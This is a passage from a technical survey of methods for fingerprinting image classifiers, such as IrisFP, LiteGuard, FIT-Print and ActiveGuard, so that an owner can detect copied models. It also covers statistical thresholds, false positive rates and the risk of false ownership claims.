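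They collect 20 fingerprints from the suspect model, which takes 4,000 queries at 200 outputs per fingerprint. They then use a t-test to check whether the suspect's average similarity is higher than that of known independent models by more than chance would explain. At the usual 5% level, the test identified all the distilled copies. The AUC was 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet, while IPGuard reached 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61. The method still separated copies from independent models when the suspect model returned only its top class.

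The test did not include independent models with the same design as the protected one, and these may be the hardest case. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* showed that universal changes carry over well between networks of identical design, so an independent model of the same design might look much more like a copy than the tested models did.

Adversarial training also weakened the method. After 270 rounds, the copies' scores were no longer distinguishable from those of independent models, but the copies' utility had fallen by 0.17.

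### Paths across several boundaries

ADV-TRA, which Tianlong Xu and colleagues presented in 2024, covers more of the boundary by following a path. As Geng and colleagues describe it, the method repeatedly changes an ordinary image so that it crosses into one new class after another. The fingerprint is the series of images along this path and the protected model's output for each.

The protected model might label successive versions of a cat picture as a cat, then a dog, then a deer, then a horse. The owner sends the same series to the suspect model and compares the labels. A copy should give the same sequence of labels and switch at about the same steps, while an independent model may switch at other steps or give other labels.

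In Geng and colleagues' tests, ADV-TRA recognized copies well but also flagged many independent models as copies. The computation is slow because each image on a path depends on the one before, and it took 32 minutes for a ResNet-18. Universal perturbations took four hours and 40 minutes because the method goes through the training data several times.

### IrisFP: groups of inputs near the meeting point

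IrisFP starts by placing inputs near the meeting point of all the boundaries. For each starting image, Geng and colleagues pick a target class $t$ at random and write down the probabilities they want the protected model to give:

$$p(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{C}+\tau & \text{if } y=t\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\left(\frac{1}{C}+\tau\right)}{C-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$C$ is the number of classes, and $\tau$ is how far the target class's probability is set above $1/C$. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to AnaFP's stretch factor, which uses the same letter.) With ten classes and $\tau=0.2$, the target gets 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.70, about 0.078 each. The program then alters the image until the model's probabilities are close to these values, with a penalty that keeps the change small. The altered image is called a seed.

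The logit of the seed's target class is about 1.35 higher than that of every other class. For an input beside a single boundary, with probabilities of 50% and 45%, the gap is only about 0.1. But IPGuard with $k=10$ requires a gap of 10, so the seeds are stable only compared with inputs right at the boundary. The choice of $\tau$ again trades robustness against uniqueness, and the best value falls as the number of classes grows. Geng and colleagues use $\tau=0.1$ for a hundred classes, which gives the target a probability of 11% and each other class 0.9%.

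The second step turns each seed into a group of five nearly identical images by adding small changes, each aimed at its own randomly chosen class. Suppose the protected model classifies the five images as ship, cat, frog, truck and deer. Another network will probably put most of them in the same class because they look alike, so it can match only one or two of the protected model's answers. If a model gives four of the five recorded answers, the match is much harder to explain as a coincidence.

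Some groups separate copies from independent models better than others. To find them, the owner prepares nine derived models, made by fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training, and nine independent ones. For each group of images, Geng and colleagues compute the average match rate among derived models ($\mu_D$) and among independent models ($\mu_I$), and how widely the rates vary within each set (the standard deviations $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_I$). They rank the groups by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of numbers are relative to their spread, and keep the best 40:

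$$d=\frac{\mu_D-\mu_I}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_D^2+\sigma_I^2\right)}}$$

Each group also gets its own threshold:

$$\theta=\frac{\mu_D/\sigma_D+\mu_I/\sigma_I}{1/\sigma_D+1/\sigma_I}$$

Suppose derived models match on 80% of a group's images on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent models match on 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then $d$ is 0.6/0.158, or about 3.8, and the threshold is (8 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 0.6. The threshold is always the same number of standard deviations from both averages, in this case two, so it lies closer to the derived average because the derived models vary less. A suspect model passes this group if it gives at least three of the five recorded answers.

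The final score is the share of the 40 groups that the suspect model passes. Accuracy was highest when the owner set the minimum score between 45% and 50%.

Geng and colleagues tested IrisFP on 120 derived models, made by six kinds of alteration, and 120 independent models of six designs. They compared it with IPGuard, universal perturbations, ADV-TRA and AKH, which uses images that the protected model already misclassifies. They allowed each method 200 queries. The table shows the AUCs for a protected ResNet-18.

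| Collection | IrisFP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.799 (ADV-TRA) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.806 (ADV-TRA) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.940 | 0.845 (ADV-TRA) |
| Handwritten digits | 0.854 | 0.820 (AKH) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.874 | 0.823 (AKH) |

IrisFP also led on two other network designs. Its biggest advantage was against adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where its AUC was 0.929 and no rival's exceeded 0.531. ADV-TRA scored 0.025, so an adversarially trained copy almost always matched the fingerprint less well than an independent model did. A likely reason is that adversarial training makes the copy resistant to the changes that make up the fingerprint. IrisFP had adversarially trained copies among its nine derived models, so it could discard the groups that failed on them. Even so, its AUC against adversarial training was only 0.545 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.704 on handwritten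 digits, where universal perturbations reached 0.946.

Much of the improvement comes from the later steps rather than the meeting point. On CIFAR-10, the seeds alone had an AUC of 0.691, barely above IPGuard's 0.675. Choosing the best seeds raised it to 0.748. Groups of images, chosen in the same way but with one common threshold, reached 0.812, and separate thresholds raised that to 0.893. Selection and separate thresholds could in principle also help with IPGuard's inputs, but neither was used with the rival methods in the comparison.

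These steps depend on having enough models to learn from. On CIFAR-100, the AUC rose from 0.792 with one derived and one independent model to 0.918 with twelve of each. Computing the fingerprints for a ResNet-18 took about an hour, probably not counting the time to train the independent models.

### LiteGuard: fewer models and other tasks

IrisFP uses 18 extra models and conferrable examples use 36, and both methods work only for classifiers. In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) try to remove the need for so many extra models and the restriction to classifiers. They train each input together with its own verifier, a very small model that converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the suspect model's output into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the input and the weights until derived models score near 1 and independent models near 0. The owner averages the scores from 100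 such pairs.

No step requires a decision boundary, so the output can be a predicted quantity or a generated series of numbers. But the verifier uses the whole output, so a service that returns only the top class gives it much less information.

LiteGuard reduces the training needed by using snapshots, which are intermediate versions of a model that the owner can save during training with almost no extra computation. In the main tests, Yang and colleagues used only the protected model, one independent model and snapshots from both training runs. They skipped the early snapshots, whose predictions are close to random, and sampled later ones at regular intervals because neighboring snapshots are nearly the same.

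The AUC was 0.936 for classifying CIFAR-100 images, 0.902 for predicting a protein property and 0.803 for predicting molecular properties. It was 0.977 for generating housing data and 0.971 for weather data. MetaV, an earlier method that also works on any task, scored between 0.598 and 0.854 under the same conditions.

MetaV feeds the outputs for all its fingerprint inputs into one large verifier, which easily memorizes a few training models. Replacing that verifier with LiteGuard's small separate ones raised MetaV's AUC on CIFAR-100 from 0.676 to 0.793, and giving LiteGuard the large verifier lowered its AUC from 0.936 to 0.809.

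MetaV can catch up with LiteGuard, but it needs many more trained models. On the molecule task, LiteGuard reached 0.858 with two trained models in each set, while MetaV needed ten to reach 0.849. With five models in each set, LiteGuard reached 0.944, nearly as high as MetaV with thirty.

LiteGuard's results against distillation vary widely by task. Its AUC was 0.991 for both kinds of generated data and 0.786 for CIFAR-100, where ADV-TRA did slightly better at 0.816. For the protein task, LiteGuard's AUC was 0.534, little better than guessing.

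### How the methods compare under each alteration

The broadest comparison is the AnaFP tests, in which Yang and colleagues ran seven methods on 120 derived and 120 independent models for each task. Besides the methods above, the tests included GMFIP, which trains a generator to make fingerprints that are not adversarial examples. A dash means there is no result, usually because the method can't handle proteins, which the tests represent as graphs.

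| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.887 | – |
| Universal perturbations | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.906 | – |
| GMFIP | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.892 | – |
| AKH | 0.723 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| IPGuard | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.636 |
| MarginFinger | 0.671 | 0.630 | 0.653 | – |

AnaFP leads on every task. But the 120 copies include 20 from each of six alterations, so these figures roughly average easy and hard cases, and a thief can choose the hardest. The next table separates the alterations for CIFAR-10 and adds a seventh, pruning followed by distillation.

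| Method | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Noise, then fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Distillation | Pruning, then distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.689 |
| ADV-TRA | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.742 | 0.895 | 0.857 | 0.660 | 0.633 |
| Universal perturbations | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.625 |
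| GMFIP | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.711 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.591 | 0.601 |
| AKH | 0.999 | 0.848 | 0.627 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.616 | 0.636 |
| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.616 | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.559 | 0.596 |
| MarginFinger | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.672 | 0.586 | 0.638 | 0.554 | 0.543 |

Pruning defeats none of the methods here. The test removed individual weights, which also had little effect on IPGuard in its original tests. It did not remove whole filters, which had affected IPGuard. The methods withstood the same kind of pruning less well on CIFAR-100, with AUCs from 0.737 for MarginFinger to 0.963 for AnaFP.

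AnaFP's lead is largest against adversarial training, where it scores 0.2 higher than the next best method, universal perturbations.

Distillation weakens all the methods. Pruning the model before distilling it lowers AnaFP's score further but slightly raises the scores of three of the weaker methods. On CIFAR-100, no method scores above 0.601 against distillation, with or without pruning.

Yang and colleagues also report error rates for distilled CIFAR-10 copies. AnaFP detected 80% of the copies and wrongly flagged 22% of the independent models, while ADV-TRA detected 75% and wrongly flagged 27%.

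Yang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and those methods' results depend heavily on the test setup. On distilled CIFAR-10 copies, universal perturbations had an AUC of 1.0 in Peng and colleagues' experiments and 0.679 in Yang and colleagues'. The number of queries may explain part of such gaps. In the IrisFP tests, for instance, universal perturbations got 200 queries, a twentieth of the number in Peng and colleagues' procedure.

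Results vary even between papers by the same four people, who wrote the AnaFP, IrisFP and LiteGuard papers. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they report an AUC of 0.742 for ADV-TRA against adversarial training in the AnaFP paper and 0.025 in the IrisFP paper. The scores of AnaFP, IrisFP and LiteGuard on CIFAR-100 (0.893, 0.916 and 0.936) therefore don't show which of the three is best. None of the three papers compares its method with the other two, or with conferrable examples.

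## Testing a suspect model and deciding whether it is a copy

An AUC describes how well a fingerprint ranks a large collection of models. An owner who finds a suspicious service has only one model to judge, and must decide whether its answers to chosen inputs justify an accusation, without seeing its weights. The match rate alone isn't enough to decide this, because a rate of 50% is strong evidence of copying if independent models match on 5% of the inputs, but no evidence if they also match on 50%.

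### The procedure

The order of the steps matters, because an owner who has already seen the suspect model's answers can adjust almost anything to fit them.

1. Compute the fingerprint inputs from the protected model and record its answers.
2. Run the inputs on known copies and on independent models, and choose a threshold.
3. Publish a time-stamped commitment to the protected model, the inputs, the answers and the threshold.
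4. Send the inputs to the suspect model and compute its match rate.
5. Run the same inputs on further independent models that played no part in steps 1 and 2, and compare.
6. Report the match rate together with the true and false positive rates at the threshold, and the number of models behind each rate.

The commitment in step 3 is usually a hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can work out the file from the code. The owner publishes the code at once and reveals the file only in a dispute. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), a paper on fingerprints for language models, gives two reasons for this. The owner can't search afterwards for a fingerprint that happens to match someone else's model, and a thief who sees the code learns nothing that would help remove the fingerprint.

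Step 4 needs few queries. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) found that most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and two of them got worse between 100 and 400. One method they examined, however, needs between 1,000 and 128,000 queries. A shorter test is also less likely to alert the suspect or disrupt the service.

### Choosing the threshold

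Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, compare several ways to set the threshold. (This is Jian Liu's group, not the Liu and colleagues who measured transfer between ImageNet networks.) The owner can use the match rate of the best-matching independent model, which catches nearly every copy but leaves an unlucky competitor no margin. Using the match rate of the worst-matching known copy protects competitors, but a thief can then escape by altering the model a little more. Liu's group considers a value halfway between the two the most sensible in practice. They measured these rates for conferrable examples, the inputs that Lukas and colleagues designed to mislead copies but not other models:

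| Collection | Best-matching independent model | Worst-matching copy | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 87% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 14% | 46% | 30% |
| CelebA, photographs of faces | 21% | 36% | 28.5% |

A threshold doesn't carry over from one task to another, since the CIFAR-10 midpoint would miss at least one of the ImageNet copies. These copies were also easy to recognize because they all started from the protected model's original weights, which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on that model's own answers. A distilled copy would probably match on fewer inputs and could fall below the midpoint.

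### Matches by chance

Suppose a fingerprint has 20 inputs and an independent model matches each of them with probability 0.3. On average it matches 6. If the matches are independent of one another, the chance of at least $k$ matches in $n$ inputs, each with probability $q$, is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$$

A threshold of 10 matches in 20 gives a false alarm rate of about 4.8%, and raising it to 12 cuts the rate to about 0.5%. The higher threshold also misses more copies. If a copy matches each input with probability 0.7, the detection rate falls from 98% to 89%.

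Using more inputs improves both rates. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, an independent model reaches the threshold about twice in 100,000 cases, while the copy almost always does.

The owner has to commit to the inputs beforehand. By the same arithmetic, an owner who tried 1,000 sets of 20 inputs on one innocent model would find about five sets on which it matched at least 12 times, and any of those five would look like proof if presented alone.

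### Why independent models make the same mistakes

These figures are too optimistic because the formula treats the inputs as independent trials with the same probability of a match. Models trained on the same data learn from the same ambiguous and mislabeled pictures and pick up the same misleading patterns, such as a background that usually appears with one class. A network that mistakes one cat for a dog is more likely to make the same mistake on the next cat. Some independent models also resemble the protected one far more than others do.

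Suppose half of all independent models match each input with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.4, so the average is still 0.3. The chance of 10 or more matches in 20 rises from 4.8% to about 12%, and the chance of 12 or more rises from 0.5% to nearly 3%. Extra inputs also help much less. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, about 1.4% of independent models reach the threshold, compared with 0.002% when every model has probability 0.3.

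*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. When both models were wrong, random answers would have matched one time in three on one dataset and about one time in eight on another. Agreement was higher than that for 97.5% of the pairs on the first dataset and for every pair on the second. Models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture also agreed more often. More accurate models made more similar mistakes too. This could make an accurate, independently trained model look like a copy, and accurate competitors are the ones an owner is most likely to suspect.

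Image classifiers behave in much the same way, as Lukas and colleagues' tests of conferrable examples showed.

The problem can make a test unusable. Dataset inference checks whether the suspect model places the owner's training images farther from its decision boundary than other images. *Holmes* (2025) describes how dataset inference wrongly flags independent models trained on similar data. In Liu and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, one independent model scored 90 on the test's scale while one real copy scored only 73, so no threshold classifies both correctly.

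An owner therefore has to measure the false positive rate on real independent models, especially ones that share the protected model's design and training data. The number of models tested limits how low a rate the owner can claim. Even if none of the 120 independent models in Yang and colleagues' tests had reached the threshold, the true false positive rate could be as high as 2.5%, because a method with that rate would still produce no false alarms in about one out of twenty tests of 120 models.

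### How many accusations are right

The false positive rate alone doesn't tell an owner how many accusations are right, because that also depends on how common copies are.

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 services, 10 of which run copies of the owner's model, using a test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. The test flags 9 of the 10 copies and about 50 of the 990 other models, so only about 15% of the flagged models are copies. That share would rise to about 65% with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and to about 90% with a rate of 0.1%.

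The problem is much worse with distilled copies. In the same search, AnaFP's true positive and false positive rates for distilled CIFAR-10 copies (80% and 22%) would produce 8 correct accusations and about 218 wrong ones.

The calculation changes if the owner has a separate reason for suspicion, such as a former employee with access to the weights who now runs a rival service. If half of such suspects have copies, a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate make about 95% of accusations right. An accusation based on the same match rate is therefore more likely to be right when the owner already had reason to test the suspect than when the suspect turned up in a broad search.

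### A baseline made of ordinary mistakes

All of this assumes that researchers measure error rates on realistic models. Godinot and colleagues doubted that they did. To compare methods that looked very different, they split each one into three parts:

- The queries are the inputs the owner sends. They may be ordinary photographs, adversarial examples, images the protected model misclassifies, or many variants of one image.
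- The representation is what the owner keeps of the answers. It may be the answers themselves or the similarities between answers to different inputs.
- Detection is the rule that turns the comparison into a verdict, such as a threshold on the match rate or a trained classifier.

IPGuard sends adversarial queries to the suspect model, uses its answers without further processing, and applies a threshold to decide whether it is a copy. Godinot and colleagues split four published methods into such parts and recombined them into about 100 new methods. Many were worse than the originals, but some simple changes helped. IPGuard detected 10 percentage points more copies when its search for adversarial queries started from images that the protected model already misclassified.

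The Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH) is a baseline that takes unaltered natural images the protected model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. Its name comes from Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Accurate models likewise give the same answer when they are right, so their mistakes should be more distinctive.

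An exact copy always repeats the mistake. For any other model, Godinot and colleagues prove a minimum chance that it gives a different answer. Let $\alpha$ be the accuracy of the protected model, $\alpha'$ that of the suspect model, and $\delta$ the share of all images on which the two disagree. Let $\delta_C$ be the share of the protected model's mistakes on which the suspect model answers differently. Then

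$$\delta_C \ge \frac{\delta-(1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15 images out of 100. When the protected model is right, any disagreement is a mistake by the suspect model, which makes only 10 mistakes. So at least 5 of the 15 disagreements are among the 10 images that the protected model gets wrong. The models therefore disagree on at least half of those images, compared with 15% of all images.

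The guarantee is weak when two good models make similar mistakes. If both are 95% accurate and disagree on 5% of images, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The guarantee also covers only exact copies and different models, so it doesn't show that an altered copy will still repeat the mistakes.

Godinot and colleagues ran AKH and five other methods on two public benchmarks, ModelReuse and SACBench, with 100 queries each. The table shows the percentage of copies each method detected while wrongly flagging at most 5% of independent models. SAC also uses misclassified images, but compares the model's outputs for every pair of them. ModelDiff compares the outputs for an image and its adversarial version, and ZestOfLIME uses images with parts blanked out.

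| Method | Fine-tuned | Retrained for a new task | Pruned | Distilled from probabilities | Distilled from classes | Distilled from classes, adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKH | 100 | 100 | 91 | 78 | 46 | 92 |
| SAC | 100 | 100 | 92 | 81 | 59 | 100 |
| ZestOfLIME | 100 | 78 | 86 | 74 | 38 | 29 |
| ModelDiff | 100 | 100 | 94 | 59 | 14 | 16 |
| IPGuard | 100 | 100 | 94 | 64 | 12 | 2 |
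| Random photographs | 100 | 48 | 71 | 46 | 7 | 6 |

AKH performs about as well as the best elaborate methods, and far better than IPGuard on distilled copies. Random photographs (last row) identified every fine-tuned copy, though they should make poor fingerprints. This result is more troubling for the benchmarks. It can only happen if the benchmark's independent models often disagree with the protected model on ordinary photographs, which a serious competitor's model would rarely do.

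Another weakness of SACBench is that its pairs of models vary little, and its copies are unusually easy to tell from independent models by their mistakes. This suits SAC, which comes from the same paper as the benchmark. Godinot and colleagues conclude that most of the benchmark tasks are too easy to reveal differences between methods, with distillation the main exception.

AKH did less well in the 2026 comparisons. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it did worse than AnaFP on all four tasks. On CIFAR-10, it identified 63% of the distilled copies but also wrongly flagged 40% of the independent models, only slightly better than IPGuard's 58% and 46%. A likely reason is that the independent models in this comparison were trained on the same task as the protected model and so shared more of its mistakes.

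Geng and colleagues found that AKH did worse than IrisFP in all 11 of their settings, but better than every older method in five. It did worst on adversarially trained copies, with an AUC of 0.22 on CIFAR-100 and 0.20 on Fashion-MNIST. These copies repeated the original model's mistakes less often than independent models did.

These results go against Godinot and colleagues' view that methods based on adversarial examples are more brittle than those based on natural images, since AnaFP and IrisFP both use adversarial examples. But they don't change that assessment for most of the older methods. AKH also takes only about 20 seconds to compute for a ResNet-18, compared with 33 minutes for AnaFP, so there is little reason to use a new method that can't outperform it.

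### False claims of ownership

An owner can misread the evidence in good faith or fabricate it. Liu and colleagues studied an accuser who wants to claim models that other people trained independently.

A fingerprint is evidence of copying only if independent models don't match it. Most methods rely on the owner to choose inputs with that property, but a dishonest accuser can instead register inputs that mislead almost any model trained for the task. The accuser's own model gives the recorded answers, and the time stamp is genuine. When a competitor later releases a model for the same task, that model also matches, even though the accuser knew nothing about it when registering the fingerprint.

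With conferrable fingerprints on CIFAR-10, an independent model with a different design and different training data matched on 94.3% of such inputs, above even the strictest threshold of 87%. The match rate also exceeded the strictest threshold on ImageNet (72.6% against 46%) and for Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service (68.4% against 36%).

Liu and colleagues tried false claims against six watermarking and fingerprinting methods in seven settings each. All 42 attempts passed the midpoint threshold, and the strictest threshold stopped only 7. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model had 75% accuracy could falsely claim a model with 86.3% accuracy.

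The attack requires training data similar to the competitor's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer. But these tests were run on the assumption that everyone time-stamps their claims, and Liu and colleagues knew of no model whose owner had done so. Without a time stamp, the accuser can query the competitor's model first and make inputs that work on that model alone, which are much harder to expose.

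Competitors can partly protect themselves from false accusations with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. It is also an odd remedy, because innocent companies have to accept these drawbacks to avoid being accused.

### FIT-Print: a target fixed in advance

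*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods which compare outputs more loosely have a similar weakness. An accuser can register images so easy that every competent model classifies them correctly with high confidence. For ModelDiff on photographs of dogs, such images reduced the average distance between the protected model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies averaged 0.108, so the independent models were now closer to the protected model, on average, than the copies were.

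Shao and colleagues blame the freedom these methods allow. Whatever the protected model answers becomes the fingerprint, so an accuser can choose from a vast range of inputs. In FIT-Print, the developer instead picks a 256-bit target, such as a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white logo, and alters the inputs until the protected model's answers reproduce it. The developer then registers the model, the inputs and the target with a third party.

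FIT-ModelDiff, one of two versions, uses a pair of images for each bit, an original and a slightly altered copy. It measures how similar the model's two lists of probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts about 0.92. The bit is +1 if the result is positive and −1 otherwise. The developer adjusts each altered image until its bit matches the target.

FIT-LIME divides an image into 256 rectangles, blanks out random combinations of them and records how uncertain the model becomes. It uses these results to estimate each rectangle's importance, and takes one bit from the sign of each estimate. In both versions, the search also uses altered copies of the protected model so that the pattern survives fine-tuning, pruning and similar changes.

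To test a suspect model, the third party reads off its 256 bits and counts how many differ from the target. If each bit of an unrelated model were a coin toss, about 128 would be wrong. Shao and colleagues want the chance of a false match to be at most one in a billion, which allows up to 80 errors:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{80}\binom{256}{d}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256} \le 10^{-9}$$

This corresponds to a cut-off of 0.316 for the share of wrong bits.

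In the experiments, both versions recognized all 48 copies of four image classifiers, including copies that were distilled or retrained for a new task. The highest error rate among the copies was 0.227. Neither version raised a false alarm in 144 comparisons with independent models, while IPGuard did in 30.6% and SAC in 39.6%. Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest developer by adding independent models to the search. Error rates for independent models barely changed and stayed above the cut-off.

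The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks. The 144 comparisons use only 48 models, because each classifier's copies served as independent models for the other three. No two of the four classifiers shared both a design and training data, so the test left out the independent models most likely to be mistaken for copies.

The one-in-a-billion figure depends on the coin-toss assumption, which fails when the suspect service returns only its top class. There, an average of 36.9% of FIT-ModelDiff's bits were wrong for independent models, not 50%. If each bit went wrong independently at that rate, about 3.5% of such models would fall below the cut-off, though Shao and colleagues saw no false alarms in this setting either.

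FIT-ModelDiff's formula also makes the choice of target important. A model that hardly reacts to the small alterations gives nearly the same output for both images in a pair, so its bits come out as +1. A target almost entirely of +1s would match such a model no matter who trained it. The experiments didn't test such a target, because the logo they used was a mixture and the test of dishonest developers varied the models used in the search, not the target. A registry would have to reject lopsided targets or, better, assign a random one itself.

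Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that their method resists false claims, and that no institution yet registers fingerprints in this way. They suggest that patent and copyright offices or AI regulators could do so.

### What an outside judge would need to check

A judge would first check that the owner's commitment is older than the suspect model, and then that the committed model gives the recorded answers. Owners are better off registering a model before they release it, because otherwise a thief could register the stolen copy first.

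The judge also has to know where the inputs came from. Liu and colleagues consider a cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the stated method, but it would also have to cover the training of the protected model, and proving that would take far too much computation. It is simpler for the judge to compute the inputs. The judge can do this with fingerprints because they come from a finished model, so the owner can commit to the model alone and leave the inputs until there is a dispute. Watermarking doesn't allow this, since the owner has to choose the marked inputs before training.

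If the accuser supplies the inputs, the judge can run them on its own independent models. A fingerprint that also flags those models is worthless as evidence of copying. The judge's models should include networks that share the protected model's design, training data and public pretraining. The judge should keep these models private and limit how many claims an accuser can bring. Otherwise, the accuser could learn to imitate them through repeated claims and design a fingerprint that flags the real target but not the judge's models.

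Liu and colleagues add that the judge should set a single threshold for all claims before receiving any. The judge would have to train a model, fingerprint it, and measure how copies and independent models score. Testing the suspect model takes only ordinary queries, which the judge can send without warning the company that runs it.

The accuser should also disclose how many other services they tested and why they suspected this one. Otherwise, if the test has a 5% false positive rate, the judge can't tell whether a match came from a single well-founded test or from a search through a thousand services.

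## Identifying a user by a chosen class and confidence

An owner who sells access to a model also needs to know which customer is using it, which a model fingerprint can't show. *ActiveGuard*, by Xue, Sun and colleagues, therefore gives each customer a different adversarial example. The owner computes each example so that the protected model assigns it to a chosen class $t$ with a chosen confidence $c$, and this pair identifies the customer.

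One customer might receive a small photograph that the model classifies as an airplane with confidence 0.20, and another might receive one that it classifies as a truck with confidence 0.30. Each customer submits their photograph before using the service. A control layer after the model's output checks the confidence and gives random answers to anyone whose photograph fails the check.

### Why the confidence lies between 0.10 and 0.50

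The scheme works only if non-customers rarely produce a valid response by accident. A well-trained classifier usually assigns high confidence to ordinary images and, according to Xue and colleagues, to standard adversarial examples. They reserve confidences from 0.10 to 0.50 for customers because "very few inputs" fall in that range.

The lower limit follows from the number of classes. The probabilities of the ten classes add up to one, so the highest must be at least 0.10, and it equals 0.10 only when all ten are equal. Above the upper limit, one class has more probability than all the others together.

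Low confidence requires an unusual image. If the top class has a probability of 0.20, the other nine classes total 0.80 and each must be below 0.20, so at least five of them must have nonzero probability. Such an image, much like the seeds in IrisFP, lies near the meeting point of several decision boundaries, where a clear photograph of a horse rarely falls.

How rare these responses are depends on the model, and Xue and colleagues tested only two networks with ten classes each. A network that chooses among a thousand classes, including dozens of dog breeds, probably gives many ordinary photographs a confidence below 0.50. The owner of such a model would need a different confidence range.

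### Computing the fingerprint

ActiveGuard modifies Carlini and Wagner's attack. The owner starts from an ordinary image $x$ and searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+\alpha\,g(x'), \qquad x'=\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(\delta)+1)$$

The first term keeps the change small, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the second term gets. The search adjusts $\delta$, which can take any value. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel's brightness stays between 0 and 1. The function $g$ describes the response the owner wants:

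$$g(x')=\max\left(\max_{k\neq t}Z(x')_k-Z(x')_t,\;0\right)+\left|Z(x')_t-c\right|$$

The first part is Carlini and Wagner's loss with $\kappa = 0$. This part equals zero once no other class has a higher logit than $t$. Xue and colleagues added the second part to bring the confidence close to $c$.

The formula mistakenly compares $Z$, which Xue and colleagues define as the logit, with $c$, which is a probability. If the target's logit is 0.40, the second part is zero whatever the other logits are. But the target's probability is about 14% if the other nine logits are all 0, and about 40% if they are all −1.39. Both images satisfy the formula perfectly, though only the second has the intended confidence. Adding 5 to every logit would also raise the second part from 0 to 5 without changing any of the probabilities.

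The scheme needs the target's probability $p_t$ instead:

$$g(x')=\max\left(\max_{k\neq t}Z(x')_k-Z(x')_t,\;0\right)+\left|p_t(x')-c\right|$$

Nearly all the fingerprints in the experiments reached their intended confidences, so the program presumably used the probability and the error is only in the notation.

The first part is still necessary because $c$ is below 0.50. The model could give the target class a probability of 0.40 and another class 0.45, and would then predict that other class. This couldn't happen if $c$ were above 0.50.

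### From the model's answer to a customer

With $K$ classes and $T$ permitted confidences, the owner can form $K\times T$ pairs. Xue and colleagues number the classes from 0 to $K-1$ and the confidences from 1 to $T$, and assign class $i$ with the $j$th confidence to customer $i\cdot T+j$. Their experiments used ten classes and the confidences 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, which is enough for 30 customers. Horse is class 7 in CIFAR-10 and 0.30 is the second confidence, so horse with confidence 0.30 belongs to customer 7 × 3 + 2 = 23.

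The search seldom reaches the chosen confidence exactly, so the owner allows an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. To check a picture, the control layer takes three steps:

1. It reads the model's top class and the probability of that class.
2. It finds the permitted confidence closest to that probability.
3. It accepts the picture if the difference is less than $\varepsilon$.

If the model outputs "horse" with confidence 0.305, the owner identifies customer 23. If the confidence is 0.325, the closest permitted value is still 0.30, but the difference is too large, so the check fails.

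Each permitted confidence takes up an interval $2\varepsilon$ wide. If the owner fills the range from $z_1$ to $z_2$ with such intervals, the number of customers is

$$N=\frac{K(z_2-z_1)}{2\varepsilon}=\frac{10\times(0.50-0.10)}{0.02}=200$$

Xue and colleagues list the confidences for this case as 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and so on up to 0.48, which gives twenty values for each of ten classes. The first value is hardly usable, because a top probability of exactly 0.10 means all ten classes are tied, and the class no longer identifies a customer. A more realistic limit is therefore about 190 customers. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would allow more customers but require a more precise search.

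### How often valid fingerprints pass

Xue and colleagues computed 100 fingerprints for each of the 30 pairs on each of two networks, a small one for MNIST handwritten digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10 photographs. For each pair, 96% to 100% of the digit fingerprints and 99% to 100% of the photograph fingerprints passed. The failures were 26 of the 3,000 digit fingerprints, including 10 aimed at the digit 4, and 3 of the 3,000 photograph fingerprints.

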